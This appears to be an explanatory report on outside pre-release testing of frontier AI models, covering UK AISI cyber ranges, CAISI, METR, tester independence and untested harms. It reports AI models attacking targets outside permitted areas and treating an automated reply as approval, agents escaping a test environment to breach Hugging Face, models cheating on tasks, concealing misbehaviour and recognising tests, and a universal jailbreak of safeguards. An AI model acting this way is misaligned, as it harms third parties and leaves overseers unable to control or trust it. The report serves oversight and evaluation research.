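GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted area in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. As in July, the attacks involved fake identities and malicious code. UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that the test covered only certain local systems. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets elsewhere.

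GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor would presumably have said no, so the model might cause fewer problems where a person answers its questions and more where companies leave agents to work alone.

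The model may also have realised that the internet was simulated. UK AISI considered this the main limitation of its results. A model that recognises a simulation might attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or behave better because it expects someone to be watching. After reading the transcripts and considering the earlier incidents, the institute concluded that GPT-6 Astra might attempt such attacks in the real world.

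OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour, but nothing in the published account suggests that the company changed them because of the test. On 9 September, OpenAI did revise the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding a warning that a lack of observed failures does not prove that a model is reliable in every setting. OpenAI presented the revisions as clarifications of its own tests, so they may have had nothing to do with UK AISI.

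### The Zero Energy test

By the autumn, UK AISI had built harder ranges, and the hardest was Zero Energy. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute designed the network with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review it. Unlike in The Last Ones, the designers did not deliberately leave a way in, so a model had to find a route they did not know about.

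On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault ended its twelfth early. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. These results are more decisive than those from The Last Ones, because a model that succeeds 12 times out of 12 very probably has a true success rate above 75%.

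The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both models formed theories about how the defences worked, tested them and built their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying he had expected this series of tests to last much longer.

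There were several reasons why the simulated network was easier to attack than a real one might be:

- An error in the network's setup gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to break into first. They still had no passwords.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team to notice an attack and respond.
- The testers had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation.

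The network also had no cloud services, which most companies use, and no real employees. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC, who said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

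UK AISI kept the internet off throughout. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. OpenAI told reporters that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the released GPT-6.2 Astra had stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests. Customers who want wider access must pass an additional security review, as TRT Haber also reports. OpenAI did not say whether it had planned these restrictions before it saw the results.

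The findings may be most useful to people who defend networks. The NCSC told British organisations to reassess their risks, disconnect systems that do not need the internet and take old ones offline. They may not have long to prepare. In July, UK AISI had estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. If that gap held, an open model could match GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027, and developers cannot enforce safeguards on a model whose weights are public. The estimate comes from other tests, though, and the gap might be larger for an attack as long as this one.

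### CAISI's unpublished record

UK AISI's results are only part of the evidence, since CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. NIST did not list them or say how many had a public report or how many covered American models.

At least three public reports, all from late 2024, cover American models. Two are the reports on Sonnet and o1, and the third is on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested that October and November. Meta had already released the model's weights, and NIST said the institutes ran the exercise to learn how to test together rather than to produce new results. They used standard benchmarks, including one in 14 languages, and knew that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart.

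Only two detailed reports cover American models that the institute tested before release. The companies' accounts from September 2025 cover a few more products but give far fewer results. Even if NIST had published ten other reports by May 2026, at least 27 of the evaluations would still have had no published report. Some of these evaluations may have involved classified work or unreleased products, and others may have been routine tests that found nothing unusual.

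CAISI has continued to publish some results. In July 2026, it and the British institute released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was behind the leading closed American models in hacking. They published the assessment about a week after Moonshot released the model and shortly before the company planned to publish the weights. The two governments can therefore publish quickly, at least when they do not depend on the developer for access.

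UK AISI has published more about named American models, but with long gaps. After the o1 report in December 2024, its blog did not describe tests of another named model that was still unreleased until November 2025. Those tests checked a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs of misaligned behaviour.

### What academics have published

The public record of tests by academics with early access is much smaller than the record of tests by government institutes. The best-documented academic case is still GPT-2 in 2019, for which both the researchers' findings and OpenAI's use of them are public.

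The academics who tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o worked as red teamers for OpenAI, so the company could combine their findings with other testers' in its documents. Readers usually cannot tell which problems the academics found.

OpenAI has not named any papers from its December 2024 early-access programme. Some may exist but be hard to identify, because researchers often mention this kind of help only in their acknowledgements, and a team might have finished its paper long after the model's release. Without a list of participants, nobody outside OpenAI can count the papers or check whether the programme produced useful findings.

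### Whether findings changed a release

There is fairly good evidence that outside tests led to fixes in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both said that the institutes' work had improved their security, and NIST agreed. Their accounts are plausible because a developer can usually repair a software flaw or retrain a filter without delaying a launch. A dangerous ability in the model itself is harder to deal with, because the developer may have to restrict who can use the model, add safeguards or postpone the release, all of which cost money.

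No published result from 2024 to 2026 describes a developer postponing a release because of what an outside tester found. This is weak evidence that it never happened, because a company could delay a launch by two weeks without the public knowing there had been an earlier date. The company might also have found the same problem in its own tests, in which case the outside result would have confirmed a decision it was already going to make.

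The published cases are also not a representative sample of all the tests. Companies like to describe flaws they have already fixed, while an institute has good reason to publish a result as striking as Zero Energy. Tests that find nothing, or that find something too dangerous to describe, are less likely to be reported. The sample also excludes models that developers withheld from testers. For example, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

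These cases therefore can't be used to calculate how often outside tests find serious problems, because the public record could look the same whether CAISI found them in five of its 40 evaluations or in 35. To show that a test had changed a release, a report would need to include when the tester told the developer about a problem, what the developer did, and whether the problem was still there when the tester tried again. On these points, the two reports from 2024 show only that the developers heard the findings before the launch.

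## Who decides what is published, and how independent are the testers?

The developer usually decides what is published about tests done before a release. Outside testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results from its unreleased models, and Google DeepMind writes the public account of its outside tests itself. So even a tester with no funding from a company and no other formal tie to it can need its permission to publish.

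### Five outcomes for a finding

Suppose a biosecurity firm is testing a helpful-only version of a model two weeks before launch, and one of its scientists sees the model correct a subtle mistake in a laboratory protocol. The firm reports this to the developer. What the public learns depends on the terms the firm accepted before testing began.

In its summer 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked each company which publication arrangements had applied to its outside testers, and OpenAI selected five.

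| Outcome | When it applies | Who has the last word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tester publishes freely | The tester ran the test independently on the released model | The tester |
| The tester publishes after OpenAI's review | The results come from the period before release | OpenAI |
| OpenAI prints excerpts from the tester's report in its system card | The two sides have agreed on the excerpts | OpenAI |
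| OpenAI writes its own summary | In some cases; the tester sees it first to check the facts | OpenAI |
| The full findings stay internal | Some testers, including governments, prefer this | The tester, by OpenAI's account |

One finding can have several of these outcomes. The firm in the example might publish a report after review, while the finding gets one sentence in the system card. To publish freely, the firm would have to repeat the test on the released model. With its safeguards restored, that model might refuse to discuss the protocol, and the firm could truthfully report that refusal while its more worrying result stayed private.

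OpenAI said that some findings from testing by CAISI and UK AISI stay internal because the tester wants them to. In the previous edition of the survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025), it had selected only the other four outcomes. The new answer may just be more complete, since both institutes were already testing its models then. Governments have a plausible reason not to publish. Attendees at a discussion of outside testing that AISI wrote up saw a tension between being open about methods and making a dangerous capability easier to reproduce. This may explain some of CAISI's many unpublished evaluations, but a government could give the same reason for withholding an embarrassing result.

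The institute also offered companies the option of giving up the decision about what to publish, by promising in advance to print an independently written report in the model card without redactions. No company chose this option in 2026.

### Why testers sign non-disclosure agreements

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which are contracts to keep information secret, so that the company can show them unpublished information. A tester who has read the design of a monitoring system, for example, knows a good deal about how to evade it. An NDA can also give the developer time to fix a flaw before anyone describes it publicly.

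The contract excerpts that OpenAI published alongside this explanation define confidential information to include unreleased models, their outputs, and anything a tester creates or discovers by using the models. Under these terms, the scientist's note about the protocol is OpenAI's confidential information as soon as she writes it. Her firm may use its work for non-commercial research and academic publication only if OpenAI approves the text first and gives written permission for any confidential information it reveals.

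OpenAI counts a model as unreleased if that version is not publicly available on the day the tester wants to publish. An early checkpoint or a helpful-only version may never be released, so results from the versions that reveal most about a dangerous ability can stay confidential long after the launch version is public. Another excerpt, which mentions researchers, ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

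The terms of the contract are also confidential, so a tester might need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what it had agreed to. OpenAI has reduced this problem by publishing the excerpts, but it calls them illustrative, and individual contracts may differ. Its early-access terms for academics, for example, do not mention publication.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The only arrangement Google DeepMind selected for Gemini 3.1 Pro was to write its own summary of the testers' main findings. It described these summaries as "high level" and said it had the final say over what went into its model cards and technical reports.

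According to the Future of Life Institute, the outside testers of the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro chose their own methods, then sent Google DeepMind their analyses, raw data and test materials. The company's experts reviewed the model's outputs, rated how severe the harms were and wrote the reports. This helps the company apply one scale to results from very different tests. But if a tester considered a result alarming and the company's experts rated it as minor, readers would see only the company's view.

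Anthropic selected two arrangements, one in which testers may publish after a review that lets the company redact material, and one in which the company writes its own summary. Google DeepMind did not report offering its testers a way to publish their own accounts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, outside organisations gave Anthropic summaries of their first findings, which the company could compare with its own investigations. Google DeepMind said it pays its testers, while Anthropic's published answers do not mention payment or other ties.

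Z.ai reported the freest terms in the winter 2025 survey, saying that outside testers could publish without its approval. But the tester it named, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, belongs to a government ministry, which could still have blocked publication.

### METR's reports on OpenAI's models

OpenAI reviewed METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 for confidentiality and accuracy before METR published it. METR disclosed the review in a note on independence, and wrote that it had not changed its "conclusions, takeaways or tone" as a result.

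In an online comment, Sato, of METR, later listed what the published version left out: details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist" of questions for OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August, six days before publication. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Readers could therefore see METR's conclusion but not everything that supported it. Sato considered the review reasonable because METR had not meant the report to serve as formal oversight.

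METR included a similar note in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. METR (2026) gave more detail in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

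METR also listed what OpenAI had provided:

- API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version.
- The model's raw chain of thought.
- A guide to setting the model up in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.
- Updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

It matters who writes the public account of an evaluation, because an accurate figure can mislead readers when quoted alone. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A company summary could have quoted only the 11-hour figure.

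METR still judged that the model was not significantly more capable than its best rivals at software and research tasks. It based this partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores were still private, OpenAI had the right to stop METR from publishing that conclusion.

### Four kinds of independence

A tester can be independent of a developer in its funding, its governance (who owns or controls it), its choice of methods, and its freedom to publish. Many testers are independent in only some of these ways.

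OpenAI's answers to a Future of Life Institute survey show that testers described as independent may still have financial ties to the developer. The survey asked whether OpenAI had commissioned independent organisations, defined as those with no financial or governance ties to the company. OpenAI said yes and named CAISI, UK AISI, METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, among others. In its next answer, it listed all six as free of governance ties, but only CAISI, UK AISI and METR as free of financial ties and material commercial dependence. It therefore did not confirm that Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular met the survey's definition. OpenAI did not classify Gray Swan or FAR.AI, which had tried to jailbreak its models.

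A university researcher with API credits is paid by the university and gets a fairly small gift from the company, such as the $1,000 Anthropic's programme offered in 2024. The researcher chooses the methods, but had to describe the project to get the credits and must still follow the usage policy, which may rule out jailbreaking. Because the credits are for released models, the researcher can normally publish without the company's permission, but for early access, OpenAI's contract excerpts require written approval to publish results from unreleased versions.

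**A government institute** gets its money from taxpayers. OpenAI says it gives API credits to all its outside assessors but does not regard them as a financial incentive, since assessors use them mainly for the tests. Ministers control the institute, and they may want the developers it tests to succeed. The British department that includes UK AISI has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind about public services and the economy. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that disclosure and recusal can deal with financial conflicts of interest, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to find and contain.

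Government institutes design many of their own tests, but they sometimes use the developer's material. When UK AISI attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, it found a universal jailbreak that worked on malicious queries that OpenAI had supplied. Those queries help test whether the safeguards block what OpenAI intended them to block, but they are less useful for finding dangerous requests that OpenAI had not considered. UK AISI has published its own results on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI lists them among the work it reviewed before publication.

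**A contracted evaluator** usually depends on the developer for income. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, API credits or both, though some decline it. The developer may have no role in running the evaluator and may let it choose its own methods. OpenAI describes this work as open-ended testing, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists "robust methodological independence" among the possible benefits of outside assessment. But OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least one baseline test through Codex, because a model can look less capable when it has worse tools. The evaluator has the least freedom over publication, because it needs OpenAI's written approval to publish.

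Unlike the other private testers, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations. It does accept free access and tokens from developers, as its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses.

Individual testers can have ties to AI developers even when their employers do not. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that develop it. AEF-1, an early standard for evaluating advanced AI models, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Disclosure lets readers take these conflicts into account but does not remove them.

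### The wish to be invited again

Even unpaid testers depend on the developer for access to the next model. An evaluator may soften a sentence without being threatened, because it knows that the company could give it less time next year or not invite it at all. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access to them.

METR's list of its own evaluations illustrates how testers depend on developers for access. Of 15 reports up to September 2026, METR marked 12 as partnerships with a developer and three as having no company involvement. Those three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights were public, so METR did not need the developers to grant access.

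It is hard to tell how much the wish for access affects what testers write, because readers can't see what testers chose to leave out. There is some evidence against a strong effect. OpenAI kept working with METR after it reported many cases of cheating by GPT-5. In 2026, METR wrote that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software, and that the model had concealed misbehaviour. METR's overall judgement of both models was reassuring, but Apollo Research kept its access to Anthropic's models after a much harsher verdict. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Apollo advised against deploying an early version of that model, even inside the company. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic still gave Apollo a pre-release version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year.

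### The developers' replies

OpenAI says that no payment depends on a test's results. Google DeepMind says the same of its payments, and adds that it checks each tester's governance and commercial dependence before the work begins. These promises rule out directly rewarding testers for a clean result, but a testing firm still has an interest in winning the next contract. If developers never paid testers, only organisations with other funds could do the work, and there might be fewer testers.

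The developers also reply that they review reports to protect confidential information and intellectual property. METR calls this "very reasonable". However, it understood that OpenAI would check only for secrets, while OpenAI writes that it also reviews publications for factual accuracy.

Most factual corrections, such as fixing the name of a checkpoint, are harmless, but some involve judgement. For example, an evaluator might say a model cheated on a task, while the developer says it found a legitimate shortcut. A developer that can refuse permission to publish has the stronger position in such a dispute. METR's accounts give no sign that OpenAI has used its power this way. Still, a contract that let OpenAI remove only secrets would protect its technology just as well and let readers judge these disputes for themselves.

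### How to read a claim of external testing

Companies often describe outside tests in a sentence such as "External experts tested the model before release." This could refer to very different things. OpenAI alone uses outsiders to run their own evaluations, to review the company's methods, and to try the model and answer a survey about it. A reader needs six facts to check the claim:

- **Who tested the model, and for what?** The company should name the testers, their subjects and any payment. For Muse Spark, Meta named Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design, but described their work as support for biosecurity, including the design of experiments and the interpretation of results. Some of them may never have tested the model themselves.
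- **Which version did they test?** It could have been an early checkpoint, a helpful-only model or the launch candidate, and the tools it could use matter too.
- **When did they test it?** Google DeepMind said that testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave interim findings before the launch and continued afterwards, so their later findings came too late to affect the release.
- **What access did they have?** This includes the safeguards, the chain of thought and the computing budget. In UK AISI's simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.
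- **What did they find?** Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately give wrong answers when a high score might block its deployment. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples it showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising a test of its alignment. A summary that mentioned only the correct answers would be too reassuring.
- **What did the company change?** Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its experiments on how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. It changed the experiments in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others.

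OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that testers report many of these details. It also asks them to explain how they checked for problems such as cheating, refusals and test questions the model had already seen. For example, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, but cut this to about six after excluding successes the model achieved by cheating. Readers would also need to know who paid for the test and what the developer changed afterwards, but OpenAI's list includes neither.

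### xAI's answer of 2025

In the winter 2025 survey, xAI said outside organisations had tested Grok-4 before its release. The table compares its answers with the six questions.

| Question | xAI's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Who tested it, and for what? | No names, subjects or payments |
| Which version? | Grok-4. xAI said it released the version used in its final safety evaluations, but not whether outsiders had that version |
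| When? | More than five weeks of continuous access for at least one tester, without dates; all outside tests ended before broad use inside the company |
| What access? | A helpful-only or base model without filters for at least one tester; query limits higher than customers' limits, but still capped; no storage of inputs and outputs |
| What did they find? | No answer |
| What did xAI change? | No answer |

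The questionnaire asked xAI to name its testers and the subjects they tested. The words "UK AISI: cyber-offense, bio-risk" in xAI's printed answer could be mistaken for that information, but they are the form's example text and also appear in other companies' answers.

The survey asked separately about the longest and the deepest access that any tester had received, so the five weeks and the helpful-only model may not have gone to the same tester. One organisation might have had five weeks with an ordinary version and another two days with the helpful-only one. If one tester had both, its access would be longer than OpenAI reported and deeper than Google DeepMind reported. The answers also imply that an outsider had some version of Grok-4 for more than five weeks before xAI's staff used the model widely. That is possible, but OpenAI reported the opposite order for GPT-5, with outside tests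 ending after broad internal use.

xAI had given a different answer a few months earlier. In the July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said it had commissioned no outside tests before release. Both answers could be true if the first concerned an older model. In 2026, the institute found no details of outside testing in the model card for Grok 4.1.

xAI also said that its testers could publish after a company review, but the institute cited no report by any of them. A need for secrecy might explain why the findings are missing. It is a weaker explanation for withholding every tester's name and subject months after the launch, unless the testers themselves asked for anonymity. xAI could make its claim much easier to check without revealing anything about the model, by naming one tester and letting it confirm the dates.

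## What goes untested?

Outside tests before release usually focus on hacking, weapons and loss of control, and rarely cover a model's effects on children, mental health or work. They can also miss the period when the developer's own staff already use the model. Several large developers have no public arrangement for such tests. Even a thorough test does not check how the company runs its own evaluations or protects its systems, and no published agreement obliges a developer to act on the results.

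### Use inside the company

In its summer 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether outside safety tests had finished before or after broad internal deployment, meaning normal use by many teams. OpenAI said after and Meta said before. In its summary, the institute wrote that only OpenAI had disclosed this, although the survey results include Meta's answer.

OpenAI's testers may have started early and finished late, and the survey had no question about how long staff had been using the model by then. But the survey included a middle option for companies whose outside tests of hacking, scheming and situational awareness (whether a model can tell what it is and when someone is testing it) had all taken place before broad internal use. OpenAI did not choose that option, so some of these tests probably finished after broad internal use began.

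OpenAI also told the institute that internal use can be dangerous because a model that tends to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems could plausibly succeed if it is also very good at hacking and can work alone for long periods. OpenAI said it was speeding up its work on evaluations, safeguards and operating procedures. It presumably wrote this by early June, at least a month before its agents attacked another company.

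That attack happened in July, when agents running on several models OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. OpenAI said the agents had been working on cybersecurity tests. One of these, ExploitGym, measures how well a model finds software flaws and attacks them without human help.

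Developers arrange pre-deployment tests because a launch is coming, so a model they never plan to launch may never reach an outside tester. For example, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol did not cover a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Both models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the research model was the main driver.

OpenAI brought METR in after the intrusion. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published their analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Such an investigation can help prevent the next attack, but it came about six weeks too late to prevent the one on Hugging Face.

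A developer could reply that the harm arose during a safety test, so more tests might have increased the danger. UK AISI had similar trouble with its own test that month. This is a good argument for running tests in more secure environments, but a weaker one for letting staff rely on a model before outsiders have examined it.

Developers can also monitor internal use themselves. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that an automated system monitors everything its standard internal coding agents do, including their chains of thought, and alerts the company to actions a user may not have intended. OpenAI did not say whether the system also covered models under test. Meta's answer suggests that a company can finish outside tests before most of its staff get the model, though it covers only one model and the staff presumably had to wait.

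### The version that reaches the public

Outsiders who test a checkpoint cannot be sure that the public will get the same model. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it had released the version of Claude Opus 4.7 used in its own final evaluations, but did not say whether UK AISI had tested that version too.

Updates raise a similar problem. Google DeepMind did not mention its late changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro in the summary it published with the model. For more detail on the evaluations, it referred readers to a report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro. One small update probably makes little difference, but after ten, the model might behave quite differently from the one outsiders tested, even if no single change seemed large enough to justify a new test.

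The product can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose a tester finds that a model cannot complete a cyberattack when it works alone with a few basic tools. Six months later, the developer gives it a web browser and lets it run 50 copies of itself at once. The tester's conclusion may now be wrong. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole system after examining one component.

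Testing an unfinished model is still worthwhile because the developer has more time to fix what the testers find, and the testers can later repeat a sample of their tests on the released product. If the scores match, the earlier results probably still apply. However, testers usually lose access to the helpful-only model when the project ends, so they can repeat only the tests that the product's safeguards allow.

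### Subjects that testers leave out

CAISI mainly evaluates models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, describes the purpose of the company's agreement slightly more broadly, saying the work would help reduce "national security and large-scale public safety risks".

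Private testers cover a few more subjects. The table shows what outsiders tested before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's review of the companies' documents and survey answers.

| Model | Subjects of outside tests |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | Hacking; misaligned behaviour |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Hacking; biology and chemistry; scheming and sandbagging; jailbreaks |
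| Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Harmful requests; jailbreaks; deception and loss of control; hacking; support for work on biosecurity |

Discrimination, mental health and employment do not appear in the table. Meta's testers may have included children's safety or self-harm among the harmful requests, but Meta did not say so. The survey also covered only the dangers each company had prioritised, so a company that had paid outsiders to test for racial bias would have had little reason to mention it.

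Developers have sometimes asked outsiders to examine these subjects. OpenAI had the University of Oregon study bias in GPT-2, Anthropic worked with the child-safety organisation Thorn, and Inflection used mental health professionals. Each company did so voluntarily, and none of the published government agreements requires it for the next model.

Discrimination is probably the easiest of these harms to test before release. A researcher could send a model the same CV 1,000 times under different names and compare the scores it gives. This requires only black-box access and very little time. But a sociologist who wanted to do this would first have had to persuade OpenAI that bias counted as "safety research" under its early-access terms.

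Outsiders do run standard bias tests on released models, such as BBQ, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions. In results that the institute collected in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 99% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 49% and Mistral Large 3 scored 14%. Answers had to match the expected answer exactly, so a low score may partly reflect how a model formats its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was listed at zero, but its overall average makes sense only if the institute excluded that score, so the zero probably reflects a technical failure. Even a perfect score would not show that an employer could safely use the model to rank job applicants.

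The evidence of harm to children comes mostly from released products. One of the institute's reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to generate sexual images of children and to undress people, including minors, in photographs. In many countries, testers cannot legally generate sexual images of children to check whether a model will produce them. They could still have tested before release whether Grok would undress a consenting adult in a photograph.

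Effects on mental health are harder to find in a short test, because they may develop over months of conversation. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged relatives who later killed themselves. In one case, the family of teenager Adam Raine alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. The courts may not accept that claim, but if it is correct, a single test before release could not have revealed the later changes.

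A model's effect on employment depends even more on what happens after launch. Testers can measure whether a model can do an accountant's tasks, but not how many accountants employers will dismiss. Anthropic's memoranda with Britain and Australia provide for sharing data on how people use its models, and that data is probably more useful for this question than early access.

Companies also leave gaps within the subjects they prioritise. In an uplift trial, researchers give some people an AI model and others only ordinary resources, then compare how well the two groups do a dangerous task. This measures the danger more directly than asking the model questions, because it shows what people can achieve with the model's help. The institute found no such trial for any of the nine companies' latest flagship models. Anthropic had run trials with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which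 experts with doctorates worked out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. A trial needs many participants and may take longer than developers will delay a launch, so results from a recent predecessor are a reasonable substitute if the new model is only slightly better.

Governments can defend their narrow focus. They employ people with secret knowledge of weapons, whom universities and private testers cannot easily replace, and a successful biological attack could kill many people before anyone corrected the mistake. Regulators, courts and researchers can study discrimination after a product is released. But one member of the institute's panel called the prevailing focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". By the time anyone can study these harms in a released product, people have already suffered them, and some, such as bias in ranking CVs, would be inexpensive to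 test for before release.

### Developers without agreements

*The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Meta on 24 June as the only major American developer that had not joined the government's voluntary evaluations. Hale reported the same day that Meta hoped to sign soon, but it is not clear whether it has. Tom's Hardware had overlooked Meta in May 2026, when it wrote that every major American developer now took part.

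The table compares the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. The grades cover all of a company's work on assessing risk, including its internal tests.

| Developer | Agreement announced by NIST | Outside tests of its leading model before release | Grade for risk assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C+ |
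| Meta | No | Yes | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Not specified | D− |
| Z.ai | No | None, according to the company | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No public mention | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No public mention | F |
| Mistral | No | No public mention | F |

A company can have outsiders test its models without signing with CAISI, as Meta did for Muse Spark. xAI did sign, in May 2026, but the institute found no details of outside testing for Grok 4.1. xAI had released that model before signing, so the agreement may lead to more testing of later ones.

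A model with "no public mention" of outside testing may still have been tested externally. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not return the questionnaire, and they may have private arrangements. Z.ai's answer is more definite, but it is puzzling because the company named a Chinese government academy as an outside tester in the previous survey. The two answers may concern different models, or Z.ai may have decided that the academy did not meet the survey's definition of an independent organisation.

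A Chinese company would be unlikely to sign with CAISI, which shares what it learns with American military and intelligence agencies. Chinese developers answer to their own government, and the institute wrote that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation. That explanation does not apply to Mistral, a French company that came last in the index overall.

### What early access means for open weights

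A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still let outsiders test the model first. Early testing may matter more here than for a closed model, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them even if testers later find a dangerous ability. With a closed model, the developer can respond to such a finding by adding a filter or closing accounts.

Testers of an open-weight model would also need to fine-tune it themselves, on biology or hacking for example, and see how dangerous it became. Checking whether it refuses dangerous requests is not enough, because people with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. OpenAI did this fine-tuning internally before releasing gpt-oss and asked outsiders to review its experiments.

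Testers with early access cannot know which version of the model people will eventually use. A year later, someone might combine it with another model, train it on new data or give it better tools. Testers can estimate before release what a skilled person could do with the model at the time, but the developer has no practical way to withdraw the model if that estimate is too low.

Once a model is released, any researcher with enough computing power can examine its internals, fine-tune it and repeat someone else's experiment on exactly the same version. Before release, they need the developer's permission to do this.

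Governments might reasonably prioritize the best closed models, since new dangers usually appear there first. UK AISI estimates that open models are only months behind in hacking ability, so testing a closed model can indicate what open models may soon be able to do. But it cannot show which open model will reach that level first, or persuade its developer to keep the weights private.

### The company behind the model

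A test can show that a model is good at hacking without showing whether its developer measured that ability correctly, keeps the model's weights secure or listens to its own safety staff. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from how models, computing hardware and a company's management work together, so testing the model alone cannot show whether the company is safe.

The developer's own evaluations matter a lot because they usually cover more subjects, with better access, than any outsider's. Suppose a company reports that its model solved 20% of a set of biology tasks. A reviewer would need to see the transcripts and check whether a software fault ended half the runs early, or whether staff tried five prompts and reported only the lowest score. An outside tester who runs a different biology test would not find either problem.

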